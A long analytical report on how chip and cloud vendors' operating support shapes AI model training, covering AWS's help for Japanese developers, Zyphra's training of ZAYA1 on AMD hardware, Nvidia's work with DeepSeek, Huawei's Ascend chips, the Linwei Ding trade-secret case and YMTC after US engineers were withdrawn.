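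It is hard to tell how well the programme worked. AWS reports on at most five models from the twelve organisations, and gives no test scores, goodput or number of failed runs. One of the post's two authors led the technical support, and the other leads the marketing strategy for AWS's generative AI products. They conclude that large-scale training is mainly an organisational problem. Reka's troubles with rented clusters suggest that there is a good deal of truth in this, but AWS sells organised support and benefits if customers believe it. METI is a better judge because it has the results from all twelve organisations and does not sell cloud services.

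### Zyphra moves to AMD

Zyphra, a San Francisco company that publishes its models openly, was already an experienced developer when it switched to AMD. In September 2025 it received the first part of a cluster of AMD MI300X GPUs from IBM Cloud under a multi-year agreement. IBM (2025) called the cluster the first large dedicated training cluster on IBM Cloud to combine these GPUs with AMD's network cards. IBM could therefore offer experience in running a cloud, but not much in running this kind of cluster.

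The first large model to come out of this project was ZAYA1-base, in November 2025. It is a mixture-of-experts model that has 8.3 billion parameters and uses 760 million of them for each token. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (Anthony, Tokpanov et al., 2025) describes how it was trained. Fourteen people from Zyphra, four from IBM and three from AMD wrote the paper. The model did about as well as Qwen3-4B, a good small model from Alibaba. It was better at difficult mathematics and slightly worse on general knowledge.

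The cluster had 1,024 GPUs. Each training step took 2.5 seconds and covered about 17 million tokens, so the first 12 trillion tokens would take three weeks without interruptions. Zyphra started from Megatron-LM, Nvidia's free training framework. A basic version mostly worked on AMD's chips without changes, and most of the effort went into making it fast.

### Matrix sizes and communication

Training consists largely of multiplying matrices. Multiplying an M×K matrix by a K×N matrix takes about 2MNK arithmetic operations. The time also depends on the matrices' shapes, because a chip works on blocks of fixed sizes, and matrices that don't divide evenly into those blocks leave part of the chip idle.

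AMD offers two libraries for matrix multiplication, each with many algorithms. Anthony and colleagues searched through combinations of the matrix dimensions M, N and K, found the fastest algorithm for each combination and stored the results in a lookup table for the training program. They also rounded ZAYA1's dimensions to sizes that suit the MI300X chip. To reach its top speed, the chip needed about 200 billion operations in one multiplication, equivalent to multiplying two square matrices with about 4,600 rows each.

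In a mixture-of-experts model the sizes keep changing, because the router sets how many tokens each expert gets. When 16 experts share a passage of 4,096 tokens, each gets 256 on average. Zyphra tuned for 128 to 384 tokens per expert and left out the very uneven cases to keep the table small.

A training recipe written for Nvidia's chips uses model dimensions chosen for those chips. Anyone who moved the recipe to AMD's chips could keep the dimensions and probably lose some speed, or change them and train a slightly different model that nobody had tested.

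Communication inside a server caused a less obvious problem. In Nvidia's servers a switch connects the eight GPUs, so even two of them can exchange data at full speed. In AMD's, every pair of GPUs has its own link, and the speed available to each GPU is

B = (n − 1) · 64 gigabytes per second

where n is the number of GPUs taking part. With all eight, each GPU gets 448. With two, it gets only 64, because the other six links have nothing to carry. A program written for Nvidia might split a layer between two GPUs and run well, then slow down badly on AMD for no visible reason.

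Zyphra's first rule was to split work across all eight GPUs in a server or not at all. It usually didn't need to split work, because each MI300X has 192 gigabytes of memory, enough for a full copy of ZAYA1. Most of the training needed only data parallelism, with the optimiser state divided among the GPUs. Zyphra broke the rule when it moved to 32,000-token sequences, which it split between pairs of GPUs, overlapping much of the slow communication with computation.

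The team had to decide how much gradient data to send between servers at a time. Small messages waste time on fixed overheads. Very large ones use the network well but leave fewer chances to send data while the chips are computing. Zyphra measured the message size at which AMD's network reached full speed and set the buffer to that size.

The team also worked out its storage needs in advance. A program that feeds text to the chips fetches some of it before training starts, so slow storage may show up only when that supply runs out. Zyphra calculated that ZAYA1 needed about 6,600 reads per second if the data was well arranged, and perhaps eight times as many if it was badly scattered. The storage could handle 70,000 reads per second, enough even for badly scattered data.

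### The optimiser

Zyphra trained most of the model with Muon, the optimiser that Arcee also used. Muon takes the matrix of recent gradients, X, and adjusts it so that no single direction of change dominates. It does this by repeating the following calculation five times, with fixed numbers a, b and c:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

Here Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns exchanged. Computing XXᵀ and (XXᵀ)² takes much of the time. Both products are symmetric, so the number in row 3, column 7 equals the one in row 7, column 3. Zyphra wrote GPU code that calculates half of each matrix and copies it into the other half, which roughly halves the arithmetic for those products.

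The other difficulty was memory, because Muon has to work on a whole matrix at once but the chips hold the optimiser's records in slices. Zyphra began with code published by Kimi's developers, which temporarily gathers all the parameters on every chip. For ZAYA1, that copy would have made up 99% of the optimiser's memory use. Anthony and colleagues noticed that the full copy was unnecessary, because each chip's slice is continuous and can cut through at most two matrices, one at either end. The chip can get the missing pieces from its neighbours.

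Neither improvement depends on AMD's hardware, so a laboratory using Nvidia's could adopt both. Other improvements were more specific to AMD. The company provides a tool that converts code written for Nvidia's GPUs, but the converted code ran slowly for one common operation, which keeps the numbers in each layer at a stable size. Zyphra therefore wrote its own code for that operation.

### Faults on a new platform

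Zyphra built a program called Aegis to monitor the logs and dashboards. When a run fails, Aegis alerts the staff and suggests a cause. If it recognises a fault that has a known fix, it applies the fix automatically, and it can send commands to IBM's cloud to restart or replace a server. When a GPU breaks, Aegis moves the run to another server, and the server with the broken GPU goes back to IBM for repair.

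Many hardware problems produced the same error from the network cards. The fix could be to restart a card or port, or to clean or replace the optical part at the end of a cable. Finding the bad card took tedious testing, so Zyphra wrote scripts to do it. Links also dropped out and reset themselves, which froze the run for 60 to 200 seconds. If the software timed out too early, each of these pauses became a crash. Zyphra therefore set a long timeout, though this meant it might not notice a job that was really stuck. Arcee's three-minute alarm would have gone off during the longest pauses.

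About once a week the loss jumped because a single GPU was silently corrupting data. Until Zyphra traced the problem to that GPU, Aegis restarted the run from an earlier point after each jump, and the loss continued as before.

Saving a checkpoint became more than ten times faster, which let Zyphra save more often. The original program gathered the optimiser state in one place before writing it. In the new version, each chip writes its own part, and training continues while the files are written to disk. By the paper's formula, a full checkpoint of ZAYA1 is about 85 gigabytes, of which 68 are optimiser state. Divided among 1,024 chips, the optimiser state is about 67 megabytes per chip.

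### Who did what

The paper doesn't say what each author contributed, so the work can be divided only roughly. Anthony and colleagues call Aegis an in-house system and present the GPU code as their own, though they credit AMD's Primus software with some of that code and some of the monitoring tools. They thank IBM for putting the cluster together at short notice and working closely with Zyphra on its operation, and AMD's teams for "invaluable and continuing support", which they don't describe.

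An undated AMD customer story adds some detail. AMD and IBM lent Zyphra a few servers before the cluster arrived, so Zyphra's engineers could adapt and test their software early. Beren Millidge, Zyphra's chief scientist, said this meant they were "not starting from zero" when the cluster came online, and AMD adds that the early work helped them reach stable training in about two weeks. IBM kept spare servers ready. AMD helped isolate a server that occasionally corrupted data, possibly the one that caused the weekly jumps in the loss. Millidge also valued being able to read the source code of AMD's libraries, which let Zyphra investigate some problems without waiting for AMD.

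AMD seems to have supplied knowledge of its products and IBM to have supplied a working cluster, while Zyphra did most of the work on the training system. Zyphra's Anthony had co-written a 2024 study on fitting model shapes to hardware. A customer with less expertise would have needed much more help from AMD and might not have known what to ask.

AMD's press release (AMD, 2025) gives the company a somewhat larger role than the paper does. It attributes the faster checkpoints to "AMD optimized distributed I/O", while the paper calls the method "our checkpointing scheme" and explains it without mentioning any special AMD software. Both accounts may be partly true, since Zyphra's code ran on AMD's software.

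Some of the figures don't match either. AMD lists 20 trillion training tokens for the later ZAYA1-8B, but the phases in Zyphra's technical report add up to about 14 trillion. Millidge said Zyphra had trained about 20 trillion tokens on the cluster, which probably included other models, so AMD seems to have reported the cluster's total as the model's. AMD also says Zyphra pretrained the model on 1,536 GPUs, but a footnote to its November 2025 press release gives 128 servers of eight GPUs each, or 1,024. The larger figure may describe the cluster after it had grown.

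Millidge is also quoted as saying he had "zero problems" with AMD's networking, which is surprising after the paper's account of faulty cards and dropped links. But he was speaking about the later, larger cluster, and the network may well have improved by then. He reports regular uninterrupted runs of 24 hours, many of 48, and one of about 72. If failures happen at random, once a day on average, about one run in seven will last longer than 48 hours and one in twenty longer than 72. The long runs are therefore about what one would expect from a cluster that stops once a day. On 1,536 GPUs that is one failure per 37,000 GPU-hours, which is better than the rate Nanos and colleagues assumed for good providers but worse than Meta's when it trained Llama 3. This is a respectable result for new hardware, but less impressive than the customer story suggests.

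### Why the vendors helped

AWS makes money by renting out computing power, and a team that can't get its cluster to work won't rent a bigger one, so AWS gains from teaching it. Free advice may also have helped AWS find users for its Trainium chips, which needed them. In an earlier support programme, in 2023, 12 of the 15 selected companies chose servers with these chips, according to AWS slides (2025). AWS's *Building national foundation models* tells governments that many successful national programmes run on its cloud rather than in their own data centres, and GENIAC is useful evidence for that pitch.

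This motive favours standard help that AWS can give to many customers cheaply, such as templates and workshops. It also gives AWS more reason to make customers competent than to make them independent. Customers practise on AWS's storage, network and monitoring tools, and some of that knowledge would be of little use elsewhere.

Most laboratories train on Nvidia's chips, and SemiAnalysis had found that cloud companies ran AMD's clusters much less well than Nvidia's. AMD therefore needed to show customers considering a large order that somebody had trained a serious model on its hardware. The product page for Primus, AMD's training software, now cites ZAYA1 under the heading "Tested at Scale, Proven in Production". AMD's *Introducing Instella-MoE* reports that the company has also trained a 16-billion-parameter model of its own from scratch. That shows the chips work, but an outside customer's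 results are more convincing.

Forbes' *Artificial Intelligence Lab Zyphra Raising $500 Million To Challenge Nvidia Dominance* (2026) reported in May, citing unnamed sources, that AMD had committed money to Zyphra's new funding round. AMD's investment arm also co-led a $350 million round for TensorWave, the cloud company whose machines run Zyphra's service for finished models. If the report is right, AMD would gain from Zyphra's success as both supplier and investor, which makes its praise for Zyphra somewhat less reliable.

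A vendor in AMD's position may give its first showcase customer far more attention than the contract requires. The tenth customer's success will do much less to prove that the platform works, so that customer can expect less help, though it will benefit from software that earlier customers improved. A company willing to adopt a new platform early therefore has a chance to get experienced engineers cheaply. A secretive buyer can't offer the vendor a public success, so it would have to rely on the size of its order.

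AMD also passes on lessons, but more publicly than AWS did in its chat channels. At an AMD event in July 2026, listed in AMD's *Zyphra* (2026), Zyphra had 15 minutes to explain what it had learned from training its next large model. The 2025 paper is more useful because it publishes measurements of AMD's network and chips that any later customer or rival can use for free.

### Whether the customers needed less help later

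Zyphra released ZAYA1-8B in May 2026. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) lists only people from Zyphra as authors. That could mean AMD and IBM did less, or only that their engineers had less to do with the report's main subject, teaching the model to reason. ZAYA1-8B's basic pretraining, on 12 trillion tokens, followed the same two phases as ZAYA1-base's, so much of the model probably comes from the run that the vendors had already helped with.

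The 2025 paper, which had three AMD authors, called AMD's platform ready for "frontier-scale training". In the new report, Washbourne and colleagues say that they have tested it only at the size of ZAYA1-8B, and that much larger models and other ways of splitting the work still need to be tried. This more cautious statement fits the evidence better, because a model that fits on one chip avoids many of the hardest problems of large-scale training.

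Zyphra's next model was a better test of the training system. *ZAYA1-74B-Preview* describes a model with 74 billion parameters, of which 4 billion are used per token. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 148 gigabytes and the gradients another 148, so the model can't fit into the 192 gigabytes of an MI300X during training. Zyphra had to divide the experts among GPUs and move tokens between them in nearly every layer, over links that are slow for small groups of GPUs. It had predicted this problem in 2025, but it still completed about 15 trillion tokens of pretraining and three further phases of about a trillion each, extending the passages the model can handle to 256,000 tokens. The preview came before reinforcement learning, so its scores are little guide to how good the finished model would be, but the training system had clearly advanced.

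AMD says, however, that it and Zyphra kept adjusting drivers, waiting times and network cards together after full-scale training began. Nobody has published how many hours AMD's engineers spent on each model, which would be the most direct measure of whether Zyphra came to need them less.

There is even less evidence on whether the twelve customers from GENIAC's second cycle can now manage alone. In the third cycle, AWS advised ONESTRUCTION, a construction technology start-up, on a model for data about buildings (AWS, 2026), but this shows only that AWS continued to help new model builders. AWS itself did gain experience, since it kept the records from all twelve and used them to improve its templates for the next group.

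Zyphra has at least kept its experience in a form it owns. Whenever its staff solve a new kind of failure, they can add the solution to Aegis, which then handles later failures of that kind. Some of Aegis's rules concern AMD's network cards, and its commands for replacing servers are written for IBM's cloud. If Zyphra changed suppliers, it would have to rewrite these parts, but it would know from its own records which faults to look for.

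## Official and court records on buyers linked to China

AMD and AWS chose which customers to write about. What suppliers did for Chinese developers came out instead through a congressional inquiry, a leak to a newspaper and a criminal trial. Nobody involved set out to measure operating experience, so the records cover it only partly, but they include buyers that no vendor would feature in its marketing.

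### Nvidia and DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, startled the American industry in early 2025 with strong models that it had trained cheaply. A year later, the US House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), which monitors competition with the Chinese Communist Party, published a letter that its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, had sent to the Commerce Secretary on January 28. The letter says that Nvidia helped DeepSeek, and it quotes phrases from documents about DeepSeek that the committee had requested from Nvidia.

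According to the letter, the records show that Nvidia's staff helped DeepSeek train much more efficiently through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". Only the words about co-design are in quotation marks, and DeepSeek had already used them in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) to explain why its own training cost so little. The letter also quotes an internal Nvidia statement that DeepSeek-V3 needed only 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, a sentence that appears word for word in the abstract of DeepSeek's report. An Nvidia employee was probably summarising the report for colleagues.

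The press made the phrase sound more damning than it was. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) attributes it to Nvidia, so a reader of the headline would naturally assume Nvidia was describing its own role.

The committee has the documents, and they may well contain better evidence than the letter does. Moolenaar attributes the statement that Nvidia's staff helped to these records, but the letter doesn't describe what the engineers did, how many there were or how long they spent. He draws his own conclusion that the support let DeepSeek get nearly frontier performance out of H800s and so undermined US export controls. Nothing he quotes compares DeepSeek's efficiency with and without Nvidia's help. He also writes that the support dramatically improved R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, although the quoted efficiency figures are for V3.

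*Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, a Reuters story carried by The Standard, quotes Nvidia as saying that China has "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications". This responds to the charge that Nvidia aided the Chinese military, but neither confirms nor denies that it gave DeepSeek engineering help. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters.

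Some help from Nvidia would have been ordinary. The documents cover 2024. By Moolenaar's own account, DeepSeek was on no US blacklist then, and Nvidia treated it as a commercial partner "deserving of standard technical support". AMD gave Zyphra at least as much help.

DeepSeek's report makes it unlikely that Nvidia's engineers were the main reason for V3's low cost. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. The largest Llama 3 model uses all 405 billion of its parameters, so each token takes about eleven times as much arithmetic. DeepSeek chose V3's sparse design itself and had already tested it in its previous model, V2. Much of the saving therefore comes from the design and would have occurred on any vendor's chips.

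The rest came from tuning, which DeepSeek also describes as its own work. Its engineers wrote the training framework, used 8-bit arithmetic for much of the calculation and saved enough memory to do without tensor parallelism. They also designed DualPipe, a schedule for pipeline parallelism. In an ordinary pipeline, chips often sit idle until the previous stage sends them work. DualPipe shortens these gaps and makes the chips exchange data while they are calculating, which matters particularly when a model's experts are on different servers. Nvidia's engineers could still have explained how the chip or its libraries behave in some awkward case, and one such hint can save weeks, but DeepSeek had the skill to use it.

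DeepSeek's run also went more smoothly than most. The company trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, using 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 54 days. At the failure rate that Nanos and colleagues assumed for good providers, the cluster would have had about two machine failures a day, or 107 in all. DeepSeek reports that it never had to return the model to an earlier state because of a loss spike. Arcee, with the same number of newer chips, spent its first ten days on runs that collapsed. Gregory Allen, a former strategy director at the Pentagon's AI centre, told a congressional committee in 2025 that DeepSeek "did not come out of nowhere". The company's own cost figure of $5.6 million for V3 leaves out earlier research and experiments, where it presumably gained much of its skill at training models.

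Nvidia seems to have wanted to learn from DeepSeek as well. The letter quotes Nvidia as saying that it worked with DeepSeek partly to improve its own products. DeepSeek's V3 report includes suggestions for chip designers, and its later paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), makes recommendations for the next generation of AI hardware. A supplier can learn a good deal from a customer that pushes its chips harder than anyone else does, so α, the weight on the seller's experience in the earlier formula, covers only what the buyer learns.

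The letter is therefore good evidence that Nvidia supported DeepSeek, but weak evidence that the support was decisive. It is even weaker evidence of how much a newcomer would benefit, because a less skilled team might have gained much more from the same help or might not have known how to use it.

### Huawei's engineers and the Ascend chips

DeepSeek later tried to train on Chinese chips. Olcott and Wu (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips* that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to adopt Huawei's Ascend processors after R1 came out. Persistent technical problems with training its next model, R2, on them were the main reason for that model's delay. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference, which means running a finished model for users.

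The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* summarises the same article and adds that Huawei had engineers on site. Even with their help, DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run.

The story comes from three unnamed people. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) relies on the same three, so the wide coverage adds no independent confirmation. If their account is right, this is the clearest known case of a run failing even though vendor engineers were helping a skilled customer. A less skilled customer is unlikely to have done better.

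The sources do not explain what went wrong, but the hardware may have contributed. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Nvidia's B200 moves data to and from its memory almost twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C. Western chips also have faster links between chips, which a training job uses at every step. Epoch AI thinks Chinese chips might match Western ones in memory speed within a generation, though export controls on advanced memory are an obstacle.

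DeepSeek's own code may have been as much of an obstacle. Its engineers had written their communication software for Nvidia's links and tailored the 8-bit arithmetic to Nvidia's chips. They would have to redo much of this for Ascend, and every rewritten part could introduce a new bug. Zyphra did similar work when it moved from Nvidia's framework to AMD's chips, but its model was small enough to fit on one chip.

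Huawei's Ascend chips can train large models when developers design for them from the start. Huawei's researchers reported in 2025 that they had trained Pangu Ultra, a 135-billion-parameter model, on 8,192 of the chips. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, said in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator called GLM-Image entirely on Huawei's hardware. So Huawei has its own operating experience, and at least one customer has succeeded with its chips, though an image generator is an easier test than a frontier language model.

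Evidence about DeepSeek's own progress with Ascend is less encouraging for Huawei. Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report, again from unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. If this is true, DeepSeek still preferred Nvidia's hardware for development at the end of 2025, despite the official encouragement and the legal trouble. *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing* describes how DeepSeek let Chinese chipmakers, but not Nvidia or AMD, test V4 before its release. Developers usually give the big chipmakers early access so that a new model runs well at launch. The decision gave Chinese suppliers' engineers valuable practice in running a model, but not in training one.

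Huawei's offer looks much stronger for running models than for training them. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) explains how to run DeepSeek's models on a large system of Ascend chips, using DeepSeek's published set-up on Nvidia chips as a guide. DeepSeek had disclosed, for instance, that it groups 32 H800s to read users' prompts and puts nine of each layer's experts on every chip, with 32 spare copies of busy experts across the group. Each chip reads about 4,000 new tokens a second. Huawei could therefore start with a working design and a target speed. Faults also matter less when running a model than when training it, because the parameters no longer change and a broken server interrupts the users it was serving without stopping the work of thousands of other chips.

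A failed training run on Huawei's chips may still be useful to the Chinese government, because Huawei's engineers can learn to support large training jobs only if somebody runs them on those chips. A company free to choose would leave that to others and buy from a more experienced supplier, so official pressure may be the only way Huawei gets the practice. DeepSeek's attempt delayed its model but gave Huawei some of that experience.

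### The Ding case

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took files on how Google builds and runs its AI supercomputers, and he was planning a company to sell that kind of expertise. Most worries about theft from laboratories concern finished models or the recipes for making them, rather than operating knowledge like this.

The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes Linwei Ding's job at Google as developing software that made GPUs work efficiently. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account. By the end of May 2023, he had founded Zhisuan, a Shanghai start-up, and was acting as its chief executive. Zhisuan proposed to develop a cluster management system similar to CoreWeave's scheduler. The indictment describes Google's own version as the "brain" of its supercomputing data centres.

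In November 2023 Ding sent a Zhisuan chat group a document claiming experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and saying "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, invested in Zhisuan for a 7% stake. An internal memo set out plans to sell to state-controlled bodies, including government agencies and universities.

The indictment sorts the stolen material into seven categories, which fall into three groups. The material's value to another company would have depended heavily on that company's hardware.

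| Stolen material | Likely use outside Google |
|---|---|
| Specifications, machines and software for TPUs, Google's own AI chips | Limited for anyone who cannot make similar chips |
| Machines and software for clusters of GPUs | Greater, because other companies can buy GPUs, though Google's machines are custom-built |
| A special network card and its software | Limited without the card, although some ideas might carry over |

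Ding's memory of why Google's software worked as it did might have been more useful to Zhisuan than most of the files, even if some of his skill, like the heart surgeons', depended on his old employer's equipment. Going by the indictment's list, nobody could have learned from the files how to judge training dynamics.

On January 29, 2026, a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven counts of economic espionage, which requires that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Ding stole more than 2,000 pages, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The jury reached its verdict in three hours, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

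On August 20 the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven of Ding's economic espionage convictions and let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his reasons. None of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to be affiliated with the government, and nothing indicated that Ding meant to give it secrets. Chhabria wrote that by late 2023 Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government", but that the charged thefts had ended in April of that year. He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

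On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. According to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, the sentence also includes two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related investment partnerships. VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) describes Ding as convicted of espionage, two months after the judge set those counts aside.

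A court heard both sides on this evidence, so the theft is much better established than anything about DeepSeek and its suppliers. That doesn't mean the files were useful. According to the Department of Justice, Ding had told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. But Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that his lawyer told the jury that, whatever he had planned for the files, he "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". If the lawyer was right, the case cannot show how much faster Zhisuan would have learned to run a cluster with the files.

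It does show that investors would fund such a plan. A Chinese buyer of training support might one day hire a domestic company without ever knowing that some of the company's skill came from a foreign laboratory.

### What support adds to a stolen recipe

Suppose a state-backed organisation has the architecture, settings and code that another laboratory uses to train a model, but needs people who can carry out the training.

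The case for worrying about vendor support in this situation is that a recipe and operating skill multiply each other's value. Let r be the chance that the recipe is sound and m the chance that the organisation can keep a cluster running well enough to finish. If the two are independent, the chance of a good model is r × m. With made-up numbers:

| | Runs the cluster alone (m = 0.4) | Hires a good operator (m = 0.8) |
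|---|---|---|
| Its own recipe (r = 0.3) | 12% | 24% |
| The stolen recipe (r = 0.8) | 32% | 64% |

Stealing the recipe adds 20 percentage points for the organisation that works alone and 40 for the one that hires help, so a market in operating experience makes recipes more worth stealing, even if the sellers never deal with a thief.

The multiplication also puts the thief at a disadvantage on different hardware, because a recipe is most reliable on the hardware it was written for. If adapting it to a domestic chip cuts r from 0.8 to 0.5, the organisation reaches only 40% even with a good operator. DeepSeek's trouble with Ascend suggests that the loss can be large even for people who wrote the original code.

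How much help is available depends on the layer of skill and on where the supplier is.

| Layer | Domestic supplier | Foreign supplier | Left for the recipe's holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and testing the cluster | Can do it for its own chips | Offers the most widely tested designs | Little |
| Finding faults and restarting | Can do it, probably with less practice | Offers mature software and staff | Faults in its own code |
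| Tuning speed | Knows its own chips but must adapt foreign code | Has tested set-ups for well-known models | Unusual parts of the architecture |
| Judging training dynamics | May help if it trains models itself | Seldom sells help | Most of the work |
| Deciding when to stop or restart | Does not sell it as a product | Does not sell it as a product | Nearly all of it |

Domestic suppliers are at a disadvantage in the upper rows of the table mostly because they lack practice, which they can gain over time. In the earlier illustration, with α at a third and half the cost in layers nobody sells, a newcomer's first run cost 68 instead of 100 if its seller had 63 runs behind it. It would cost 84 if the seller had done only seven comparable runs. The state could close that gap by ordering more runs on domestic machines, as China appears to be trying to do. But this would result in failed or late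 models, and some of the learning would have to be repeated with each new chip generation.

The lower rows are harder to fill, especially for a thief, who can seldom question the engineers who wrote the recipe. An honest newcomer like Arcee could call Prime Intellect and DatologyAI. For example, a bug in Arcee's own code had set one of its six repairs, a penalty, to zero strength. Anyone who copied that code would have to guess whether the engineers had switched the penalty off on purpose. A good coding agent could explain what the line does, but not what the engineers had intended, unless the thief also had their notes.

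On the other hand, the original developers have already made most of the difficult choices, and the thief inherits them. A state can also draw on expertise that isn't for sale. China might persuade DeepSeek, Zhipu and other developers that have trained large models to lend it engineers or give it the recipe, so vendor support is a convenience for China. The argument that hired support makes theft dangerous applies more strongly to a state that has money and chips but no experienced laboratory of its own, and none of the Chinese records describes such a buyer.

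### What a supplier sees of its customer's work

AWS's engineers in Japan needed details of their customers' models to diagnose problems, and Nvidia's staff wrote about DeepSeek in documents that Nvidia later gave to Congress. A foreign supplier that learns enough to help with the difficult layers can also refuse further help or report what it has seen. The more help the customer wants, the more power the supplier has to do either.

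This safeguard is real but slow and unreliable. Nvidia worked with DeepSeek in 2024, and Moolenaar's letter appeared in 2026. DeepSeek's pretraining took less than two months, so the model was long finished and free to download by the time anyone outside complained. As far as the letter shows, Nvidia hadn't hidden anything. Nobody had flagged DeepSeek when Nvidia worked with it, and the concern about military use arose later.

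Recognising a stolen recipe would be even harder. Most laboratories build on published designs, so a supplier who sees a mixture-of-experts model with an unusual way of balancing the experts has no particular reason to suspect theft. The owners of a secret method are best able to recognise it, but they usually aren't the ones providing the support. A cloud company that also trains frontier models might notice, although its customer privacy rules could well prevent support engineers from discussing what they see with its researchers. Suppliers also have a financial incentive not to ask awkward questions, because doing so can lose them income from large training jobs.

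A domestic supplier is much less likely to report the customer abroad, but each engineer who helps with the secret recipe can take some of it to their next employer. Google lost more than 2,000 pages to an employee even though it restricted access to its files and logged employees' activity. A state programme that wanted to keep a stolen recipe for itself would therefore have reason to limit how many outside engineers saw it, which would reduce the help it got from them.

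Laboratories' records of failed training runs deserve as much protection from theft as their final code. Test scores from earlier models, saved checkpoints and notes on why the team abandoned a setting would give a thief much of the judgement that neither Huawei nor Nvidia sells. These records are easy to overlook because engineers may see them as leftovers from a finished project.

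## What happened when vendor support was withdrawn, and the rules on selling it

When a supplier stops helping, the buyer finds out how much skill it has kept. AI training has no well-documented case of this, but chip manufacturing does. In October 2022, new US export rules led American equipment makers to recall their engineers from Chinese chip factories within days. The case with the longest public record is Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a state-backed company in Wuhan that makes NAND flash, the memory that phones and solid-state drives use to keep data when the power is off.

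### The engineers who left

A chip factory uses machines that deposit, etch and inspect thin layers of material on silicon wafers. According to Transport Topics' *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory*, the machines' makers send engineers to install and calibrate them, replace worn parts and help fine-tune the customer's manufacturing process. This resembles the engineering support that AMD and IBM gave Zyphra.

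YMTC was catching up quickly when the engineers left. NAND makers stack memory cells vertically, so the number of layers is a rough guide to how advanced a chip is. According to TrendForce's *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions, Yangtze Memory's Efforts at Tech Catch Up* (2022), YMTC could make only 32-layer chips in 2018, when leading foreign companies made chips with 92 or 96 layers. By 2020 it was mass-producing 128-layer chips. In the third quarter of 2022 it released a chip with an estimated 232 layers, about as many as any other maker's.

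Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, the main American toolmakers, then began recalling staff from YMTC. SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker* says that KLA and Lam withdrew dozens of support staff and paused upgrades to their machines. RSIS (2022) adds that American suppliers planned to pull back research staff working in Chinese companies. Pan, Cao and Qu reported in *Tech war* that ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, told its American employees, including green-card holders, to stop serving Chinese customers. Under the rules, American companies count as "US persons", as American citizens do, so Lam couldn't send Chinese staff instead.

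TrendForce reports that YMTC also lost several of its own core employees, US citizens who had helped develop its manufacturing process and resigned to avoid breaking the rules. Simon Yang, who had run the company since 2016, had stepped down as chief executive shortly before. A newcomer that hires Americans as its own staff to run training jobs could lose them in the same way.

### What stopped

YMTC had been building a second factory that would triple its capacity and was due to open in late 2022. *US sanctions derail China chipmakers' expansion plans*, a Nikkei Asia article carried by Communications Today, describes a 2023 visit to the site. The electrical equipment was in place, but nobody had started installing the chipmaking machines, and neither YMTC's engineers nor the suppliers' technicians knew when the factory would open. One engineer said his department had begun laying off about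 10% of its staff.

YMTC also cut its orders from Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, by up to 70%, according to a source quoted by Pan in another *Tech war* article. American rules didn't stop YMTC from buying Naura's machines. The article gives two explanations for the cut. A production line needs every kind of machine it was designed for, so the Chinese machines may have been useless without the American ones. Demand for memory was also falling worldwide.

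Analysts expected a long decline. TrendForce had forecast that YMTC's output, measured in bits of memory, would grow by 60% in 2023, but cut this to 18% after the October rules. In December the US put YMTC on the Entity List, which meant American suppliers needed a licence to sell to it, and TrendForce then predicted a 7% fall. Tom's Hardware reported these forecasts in *Blacklisted YMTC May Soon Be Forced to Abandon 3D NAND*.

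### What YMTC produced afterwards

YMTC continued with 3D NAND. Its parent company applied in August 2026 to sell shares in Shanghai. The financial figures below come from the parent's prospectus, as reported by Nordqvist (2026) in *YMTC parent seeks 33 billion yuan in Shanghai IPO after profit surge*.

| Year | Most notable chip | Revenue (billion yuan) | Profit or loss (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
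| 2023 | 232 layers, storing four bits per cell | 18.7 | −19.2 |
| 2024 | 160 layers, probably made partly with Chinese machines | 45.2 | 6.8 |
| 2025 | About 270 layers | 63.2 | 14.2 |
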